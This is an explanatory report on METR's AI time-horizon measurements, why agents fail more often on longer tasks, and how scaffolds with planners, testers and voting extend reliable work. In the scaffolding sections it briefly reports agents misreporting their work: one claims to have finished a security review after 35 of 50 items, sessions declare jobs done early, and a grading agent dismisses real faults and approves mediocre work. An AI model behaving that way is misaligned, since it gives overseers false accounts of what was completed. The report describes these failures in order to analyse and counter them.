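Adding harder tasks is slow and expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off work to attempt one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars. That is 3,200 hours of specialists' work, for which the basic pay would be only $160,000 to $320,000 at METR's usual $50 to $100 an hour. But people failed nearly half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so getting two successes per task could take about twice as many hours. Bonuses and recruitment would add to the cost, and specialists who can do such work may charge more.

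TH2 extends the range of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, some of which depend on judgement. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

The 27-hour figure is lower than the old trend would predict. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best models should have reached well over 50 hours by mid-November. Going from 12 hours to 27 in that time is a doubling about every eight months. Most likely, the new tasks are harder than TH1.1 tasks of the same length, which would give every model a shorter horizon on TH2. The 12-hour estimate may also have been too high, since its interval starts at 5 hours. Joining the two suites' figures into one line therefore shows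 a slowdown that does not appear in METR's own trend.

### Did growth speed up?

The dispute is about whether the pace of growth changed around 2024 and again in the spring of 2026. The evidence for a speed-up around 2024 is much better than the evidence for a change in 2026.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the TH1.1 release, argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The speed-up also appears in METR's original task suite, where the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the trend starts in 2024. METR changed its tasks for TH1.1 and says the new ones probably differ in difficulty, but this change cannot have created a speed-up that was already present in the original suite. It did make the speed-up look larger, by shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

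The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is presumably that a company can multiply a small part of its budget very quickly, but a large part can grow only about as fast as the whole. METR's November figure still implies a tenfold increase a year, so there is no clear sign of the slowdown yet.

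Other benchmarks also suggest that progress sped up, at least on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately trained their models in these areas, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, in a setup without external tools. Companies have not focused their training on this setup, so the result would fit the reinforcement learning explanation. It is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. That is too little data to detect a change reliably.

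Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can establish whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each additional unit always means the same amount of improvement. AI research has no such scale. Human time is measured in equal units, but a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes is not necessarily as large an improvement as one from 5 to 10 hours. The doubling times describe how task lengths have grown, and drawing conclusions about ability from them requires a further assumption.

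In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The dates suggest that crossing this range does not explain the faster growth since 2023, because the horizon grew more slowly while models were crossing it than afterwards. Models crossed it between GPT-4 in March 2023, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and o1 in December 2024, with a horizon of 40 minutes. The horizon doubled about every six months in that period, then about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, entirely above the range. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, models have gained more ability since the end of 2024 than the chart suggests, and less in the two years before. The speed-up would then be larger than it looks, although this rough calculation depends on three models, one of which has a very wide interval.

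The evidence for the second possible speed-up comes mainly from Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5, with roughly twice its time horizon, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares the first of these jumps with the trend since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success was slightly above the trend line but well within the uncertainty, and its horizon at 80% success was on the line or just below it. This is poor evidence for a faster trend, since a general improvement should have shown up at both success rates.

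Todd had no METR result for Mythos Preview and instead estimated its 50% time horizon from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Mythos Preview appeared to show six months of progress in two months. Todd used the relationship between the index and earlier time horizons to predict a horizon of around 40 hours. METR's later result of at least 16 hours is consistent with that prediction, but also with the existing trend. At one doubling every 89 days, the trend would have risen from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 19 hours by the time Mythos was announced.

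Todd weighed four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index:

- It could be chance, or Anthropic catching up after it had lagged behind on the general index.
- Anthropic could have trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Progress of this kind arrives early and cannot continue at the same rate.
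- Models could be acquiring general skills of planning and correcting errors, so that each further doubling becomes easier. A reader replied that junior programmers who learn to finish tasks of several weeks do not thereby become as good as senior ones at running projects of several years.
- AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that their work had sped up severalfold.

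Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance or catching up, and the larger model, though he could not rule out the others. The next result on Anthropic's index fitted his view. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. This is only weak evidence about the fourth explanation, because Mythos Preview may have become available too late to contribute much to Opus 4.7, even though Anthropic had probably used it internally for some time before announcing it.

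By November there was more data on the index, including some from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the data with these models included no longer fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, though he accepts that the public models alone could be read that way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the index in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits it quite well. Because these index scores come from one company, they are evidence of faster progress at Anthropic but don't show how fast the best time horizons across all companies have grown.

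Time horizons on METR's tasks have therefore likely grown faster since about 2024 than they did before. It is unclear whether growth sped up again in 2026, because the old task suite stopped giving usable measurements around that time.

### Other fields

Time horizons can be very different outside METR's own fields. In METR's 2025 cross-domain study, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 50 times shorter than those for programming, which puts them at roughly one to four minutes. Their growth was similarly exponential.

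If horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, a gap like this means that one field trails the other by a fixed time. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, computer use would reach a given horizon a little over three years after programming. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 20 months. This assumes that the weaker field grows as fast as the stronger one, which is doubtful if companies train their models most heavily on work that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

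METR's headline figures are of limited use for cybersecurity because they combine it with software engineering and machine learning. BRIDGE covers cybersecurity contests but excludes the tasks that no model had solved, so it gives little idea of how far models are from solving the hardest ones.

The trend may also look different on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the real tasks models can manage inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening.

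## Why longer tasks fail more often

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time.

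Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task an agent can manage. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693. The halfway point is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that agents therefore need ever smaller improvements in accuracy to keep doubling their task length, as in METR's trend, from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75% and so on. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while task lengths are still growing exponentially.

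The calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step but notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes leaves one unrepaired per thousand steps, so it also reaches 693 steps. Better recovery can lengthen the tasks an agent can complete as much as better accuracy does.

### The half-life model

Nobody has counted the steps in METR's tasks, and different agents would take different steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, instead measures task length in minutes of human time. He assumes that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, however much it has already done.

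Let S(t) be the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. To complete a task of length t + u, the agent has to get through both parts, so S(t + u) = S(t) × S(u). Only an exponential curve has this property. Since S is one half at the 50% horizon, T50, the curve must be

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, which is why Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through each day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it must get through both days.

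By the same formula, the horizon at any other success rate p is T50 × log2(1/p). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3.9 hours, the 90% horizon is 1.8 hours and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, each of these ratios corresponds to a fixed delay. Ord calculates that with a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be just under two years.

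Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six models and found that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, while using one adjustable number per model instead of two. He compared the fits by eye and called for a formal comparison.

### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

The half-life model predicts that every agent's 50% horizon should be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6. Ord thought the ratio of about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes against 15) was close enough, given how noisy the estimates are. But later results were further from the prediction. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a ratio of about 10, or a little over 8 without the tasks that have public solutions. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts from their performance on long ones.

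Some of the gap comes from errors in the task lengths. If METR lists a task at one hour when it takes people four, an agent will often fail it, which lowers the agent's measured success rate at one hour. Barry tried to remove these errors from the results for Claude Opus 4.6, using several kinds of curve. The ratio was between 5 and 6 for all four curves that produced one, though Barry warned against relying on the exact numbers.

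A few failures on easy tasks also widen the gap. When Barry removed those failures, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the ratio came to a little over 4. So faulty measurement may explain much of the difference between 10 and 3.1, but probably not all of it.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A better explanation for the rest is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, and failed in every run on about another third. If each run had been a coin flip, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all of six runs on only about one task in 64, and failed in all six equally rarely. Its success therefore depended much more on the task than on luck during a run. Different models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues put the average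 correlation between models at 0.73.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks widens the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons even if the half-life model is right for every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 48 hours on half of its tasks and 3 hours on the other half. On 9-hour tasks, it succeeds 88% of the time on the first kind and 12.5% on the second, which averages to 50%. On 2-hour tasks, it succeeds 97% and 63% of the time, which averages to 80%. The 50% horizon is therefore 4.5 times the 80% horizon, which is in the range that Kwa and colleagues found. The gap widens because the hard tasks lower the average success rate at short lengths and the easy ones raise it at long lengths.

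Analysts disagree about how large this effect is in METR's data, so the 80% horizon is much less certain than METR's single figure suggests. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the strongest model it initially covered had an 80% horizon of only about 5 minutes for randomly picked tasks of a given length, and about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects the mix of difficulty, since METR fits it to the results on easy and hard tasks together. Barry's Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that the lower estimate came from treating errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

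### Do agents fail less as they go on?

The other possible explanation is that the failure rate falls during a run. An agent might misread the instructions at the start, for example, but rarely fail once it has understood them. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of death or breakdown changes with age. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

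S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk of failure rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones.

This result led Ord to accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. The value of k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have settled the matter, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better. Ord put the typical value of k at about 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, much closer to METR's measurements. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes and a 99% horizon of about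 37 seconds. In the half-life model, its 99% horizon would be 10 minutes.

But a k below 1 doesn't establish that agents become more reliable during a run. METR's data cover tasks of many lengths and record whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. GPT-5's results near its horizon show that the mixture exists, but nobody has shown from METR's data that the failure rate falls within a run.

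The same problem affects the comparison with people. Hamilton estimated a k of 0.37 for the people METR timed, and suggested that people correct their errors better than agents do. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, so they should have succeeded only 0.4% of the time. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the correct figure for 6 hours.) Better error correction could explain this, but so could differences in skill, since the most skilled people would account for most of the successes on long tasks. People who gave up early would also lower k.

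Hamilton found no link between a model's strength and its k. Stronger models fail less at every task length, but the shape of the curve stays much the same. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 207 and 204 days respectively. Ord found Claude Opus 4.5 puzzling because its 80% horizon was so short relative to its 50% horizon that it suggested an unusually low k, but Hamilton's estimate was ordinary. METR made a mistake in fitting its curves, which it corrected a month later. This may partly explain the mismatch, because Hamilton used the underlying results rather than METR's curves.

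Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven models. The curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success and differ at the extremes, where there is little data. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

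### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured the accuracy of each step during a run, which METR's data don't record. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model got one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because this required no planning or outside knowledge, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

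All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. They struggled when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

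The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so early errors carried forward can't alone explain the decline. They considered two causes, the growing length of the history and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they wrote artificial histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers and measured each model's accuracy on turn 100.

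When the history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more mistakes it contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it than smaller ones. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

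Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. Second, the scaffold removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models work out each turn afresh, and in the transcripts they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped non-reasoning models, which supports the second reason, but deletion only works when a model needs just the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals did not reliably help.

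Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single reply. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, and with accuracy of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one mistake in 540 steps (99.8% accuracy per step) and GPT-5 about one in 9,800 (99.99%). This difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long.

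In models without reasoning, the risk of failure rises during a run, whereas Hamilton's curves seem to show it falling. Both can be true, because if tasks vary enough in difficulty, the curve across all of them can flatten even when each run becomes riskier as it goes on. Most of the recent models in METR's data are also reasoning models, which may not show self-conditioning.

Adding numbers is very different from an agent's usual work, where the agent has many possible actions, more than one plan can succeed and mistakes can often be undone. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its search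 and paging through irrelevant results until success was impossible. These are rough judgements, since an agent may repeat itself for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

### Recovering from errors

Kwa and colleagues looked at error recovery more directly by reading transcripts of failed runs, 31 by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which came out about a year later. They sorted the runs by the main cause of failure:

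| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is probably too large to be chance, even in such small samples. GPT-4 often got stuck repeating the same action, while o1 usually tried something else. Kwa and colleagues list this ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown.

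The other rows are harder to interpret because they count failures, not how often each problem occurs, and because o1 had completed more of the easy tasks, so its failures came on harder ones. Still, half of o1's failures came from stopping too soon. Making each step more accurate would not by itself fix this, because an agent can do every step correctly and then stop before the job is finished.

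To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it. In the login bug example, running the tests again would have exposed a bad repair. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback like this, or when they had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

Recovery also depends on whether the mistake can be undone. Witkin stresses that a single mistake rarely causes failure on METR's tasks, so an agent can break a program several times and still succeed. An agent that sends a wrong payment or deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to undo the mistake. The simple formula p^n is more accurate for work like that, and agents are likely to do worse at it than their time horizons suggest.

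### Is 50% too low a bar?

After METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% horizons does not address it. METR has no data for 95% or 99% success rates. Marcus also argues that Mythos Preview did not "break" the chart by completing nearly everything in METR's suite, because the suite would still be hard enough if METR required 80% success.

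METR uses the 50% horizon mainly because a success rate near the middle is the easiest to estimate from a limited number of tasks, and because faulty tasks distort it less than they would a 99% horizon. In METR's January note, Kwa says the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought". It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall.

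Marcus is right that the suite could still measure 80% success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was just over an hour, and METR has many tasks of about that length. The model's 50% horizon was close to the suite's limit. An 80% chart would have stayed usable for longer, but it would have been more sensitive to errors in the task lengths and to occasional failures on easy tasks.

If the shape of the curve stays the same, a longer 50% horizon also means fewer failures on short tasks, so Marcus goes too far in claiming that the 50% chart has no bearing on reliability. When an agent's 50% horizon grows from 2 hours to 12, its success rate on a one-hour task rises from 71% to 94% in the half-life model, and from 63% to 86% with a k of 0.6. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. Hamilton's finding that k doesn't change as models improve supports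 this expectation.

How soon agents become reliable depends heavily on the curve relating success rate to task length. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent with a 12-hour horizon today would reach 99% success on one-hour tasks in about nine months under the half-life model. With a k of 0.6, it would take about two years, because each doubling would remove only about a third of the failures on short tasks instead of half. Progress at high success rates may also be slower on real work. Naam notes that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

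A 50% success rate may already be very useful to someone who can check an agent's work quickly. Marcus's objection matters most where nobody checks the result or where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Even with checking, METR warns in its note that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent may need help half as often, but each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

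## How agents join many tasks into one long piece of work

An agent can complete a job far longer than it could reliably finish in one run if its scaffold splits the job into parts and catches mistakes before later parts build on them. An engineer at Anthropic gave a single agent and a team of three agents the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, including a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters didn't respond to the controls because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The team, with one agent to plan, one to build and one to test, produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost.

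### Planning and dividing the work

The planner expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten stages called sprints. The planner described what the program should do but left most technical details to the builder, since a wrong detail in the plan could have caused mistakes in everything that followed. In later runs without a planner, the builder started writing code straight away and produced programs with fewer features.

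The builder worked on one feature at a time, because agents do badly when they attempt everything at once. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, an agent given only a brief request to copy Claude's chat website tended to try to write the whole site in one go. It filled its context window halfway through a feature and left no notes, so the next session had to guess what the code was for. Later sessions tended to see that much of the site worked and declare the job done. To address this, Anthropic had the first session list more than 200 features, with steps for testing them, and mark every one as failing. Later sessions could then judge progress by the list instead of by how finished the site looked.

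Agents also stop early on work unrelated to websites. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles 35 of the 50 items in a security review and then reports that it has finished. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends a crude but useful fix, a loop that asks the agent whether it is really done each time it claims to be. The agent often admits that the work isn't finished and continues.

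### Memory beyond the context window

Ten sprints can produce more text than a context window holds, and a model's recall gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes the worse recall partly to the design of language models, which relate every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models are also trained less on long texts than on short ones.

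The usual first remedy is compaction, which summarizes the work so far. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs but leaves out old tool output, and the model continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. After the sprite editor is finished, for example, the summary can omit thousands of lines of test output, but it should still record how the program saves sprites because the level editor will have to load them. But it is hard to predict what later sprints will need, and every further summary loses a little more.

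Notes kept in ordinary files are safer, because compaction doesn't touch them. Mishra-Sharma had an agent keep a progress file while it wrote a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Such a file can list the current state of the work, finished tasks, known limitations, and which approaches failed and why, so that later sessions don't try them again. Mishra-Sharma also recommends that the agent save a version of the code after every meaningful piece of work, so that the agent or a person can return to an earlier version if something breaks.

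If the notes are good, the scaffold can discard the whole history and hand the job to a new session with an empty context window. Anthropic compares this to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. The new session reads the progress file and the record of code changes, picks a feature that still fails, and leaves the code tidy enough for the next session to continue. These resets also solved a problem that compaction did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it believed it was near the end of its context window, even if the scaffold had just summarised the history. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for the newer model. The game maker's builder ran on Opus 4.5, so it worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

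The same engineers made compaction less risky by storing a complete log of the session outside the context window. The scaffold can fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular decision. The agent can therefore recover a detail lost in compaction, but it must first detect that something is missing. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event.

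Most of the published evidence for these methods comes from Anthropic, which sells them. In an internal test where agents searched for information over many steps, Anthropic found that clearing old material from the context window improved performance by 29%, and that adding a notes tool as well raised the gain to 39%.

Several agents can also share one set of notes, so a single wrong entry may mislead all of them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session wrote each note, and a way to restore earlier versions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later addition called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the notes.

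### Checking each part

Before each sprint on the game maker, the builder and the tester agreed in writing on what would count as done. The third sprint, on the level editor, had 27 criteria. The builder wrote the code, and the tester then opened the program in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. If the work fell below the threshold on any grading criterion, the sprint failed and the builder received a list of faults.

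The tester was a separate agent because agents tend to praise their own work, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Using a separate agent reduces this leniency but doesn't eliminate it. In early runs, the tester found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable. Even then it missed faults, including a wall too high to jump over in one level of the finished game. In Anthropic's own tests of a similar arrangement, a grader that could not see the working agent's reasoning raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

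A more reliable check is possible when correct answers already exist. For the cosmology program, the agent could compare its results with those of CLASS, an established program that does the same calculations, and the target was agreement within 0.1%. But for a while the agent compared results for only one set of inputs, so it missed errors that appeared only with others. After a few days the program's main results were within 1% of those from CLASS, but the program still wasn't accurate enough in every regime. Mishra-Sharma recounts that the agent also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

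### What retries can achieve

Suppose the builder has an 80% chance of getting each of the ten sprints right. The table shows the chance that the whole program is right under different arrangements. It assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that, unless stated otherwise, parts and tries are independent.

| Arrangement | One part right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| One try per part, no check | 80% | 11% |
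| Perfect check, up to three tries | 99.2% | 92% |
| Check passes one wrong result in five, unlimited tries | 95.2% | 61% |
| Perfect check, unlimited tries, one part in ten impossible for the model | 90% | 35% |

With a perfect check after each try and up to three tries, a part fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Retrying also adds little work, since ten parts take 12.5 tries on average even with no limit on tries. If the only check came at the end and every failure meant starting again, the builder would need about 9.3 complete attempts on average, or 93 parts' worth of work.

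The less reliable check does worse even with unlimited tries. Out of 100 tries at a part, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The check passes 4 of the wrong ones, which are never retried, and sends 16 back. The retries divide in the same proportions, so 80 of every 84 accepted results are right, however many retries there are. For all ten parts to be right 90% of the time, the check could pass no more than about one in every 24 wrong results.

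In the last row of the table, each of the ten parts has a one in ten chance of being something the model can never do, so even with retries the chance of completing all ten is at most 35% (0.9^10). This is a realistic worry, because near GPT-5's time horizon there were many tasks that it failed in every run. Trying different approaches may help. In what Anthropic calls a tournament, several agents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs. If the model lacks the ability, though, the task needs a stronger model or a person.

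The 35% case may still be preferable to the 61% case. A perfect check identifies the impossible parts, on average one in ten, and a person can do them. When a check lets mistakes through, the program is wrong 39% of the time and nobody knows which part to look at.

### Fewer and larger parts

Splitting a job into parts helps because the work can be checked between them. Without those checks, splitting doesn't change the chance of success in Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of ten parts has an 11% chance of completing the whole job, whether it works in parts or in one run. Splitting also adds handovers, where information can be lost. If each handover has a 2% chance of losing something essential, nine handovers will spoil about 17% of jobs.

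Agents with longer time horizons can split the same work into fewer parts. If the builder's horizon grows fivefold and its success curve keeps its shape, it can do five sprints' worth of work with the 80% success rate it used to have on one sprint. The game maker then needs two parts instead of ten, with one handover. Without any check, the chance that every part succeeds rises from 11% to 64%. With the check that misses one wrong result in five, it rises from 61% to 91%. This assumes that a large part is as easy to check as a small one, which is doubtful because the tester has five times as much to look at.

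The engineer saw something like this when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. He removed the sprints, moved the tester to the end of the build, and requested a music production program that runs in a browser. The builder worked coherently for over two hours without sprints, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The tester still found faults, reporting that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and later that the recording button did nothing. The two projects used different models and built different programs, so they are not a controlled comparison, but the results fit the arithmetic. The stronger model could work without sprints, though its output still needed checking. The engineer concluded that a separate tester is worth its cost only for work beyond what the model does reliably alone.

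### A million steps without a mistake

MAKER, a system built mainly at Cognizant AI Lab, takes the opposite approach and splits a task into the smallest possible parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, and failed beyond that. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

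Each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it replies with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold passes that position to the next call. No call includes the full move history, so the context stays short.

The scaffold asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

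1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Suppose p is 99.9%, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies. With one answer per move, the model would make about a thousand mistakes on the way to the end. With a lead of two, it would have a 35% chance of making none, and with a lead of three, 99.9%.

This reliability required at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln s. A task of two million steps would cost about 2.1 times as much as one of a million. Each call was cheap because a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough. Splitting the task into larger parts would have made voting far more expensive, since two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly. With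 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would raise the expected cost more than 10,000-fold.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model made the same mistake on a move every time, more votes would confirm the mistake. To test for this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. A few moves in the full run were still unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold also threw away any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because such replies suggested that the model had become confused. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

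### Why most work can't be divided this way

The researchers gave MAKER a complete strategy in every prompt, which determines the correct move for every position of the disks. The next call needs only the current position, and the answers are short enough for two correct ones to be identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan without error, separately from whether they can find one.

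The game maker has none of these advantages. Nobody could have listed its steps in advance. A problem in the seventh sprint may reveal that the method of saving sprites chosen in the first was wrong. Two good level editors will share few lines of code, so a scaffold can't count votes by comparing them. Another model would have to judge whether they do the same thing, which brings back the problem of unreliable checks. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents propose ways of dividing a task and vote on them, with promising first results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to find a division for.

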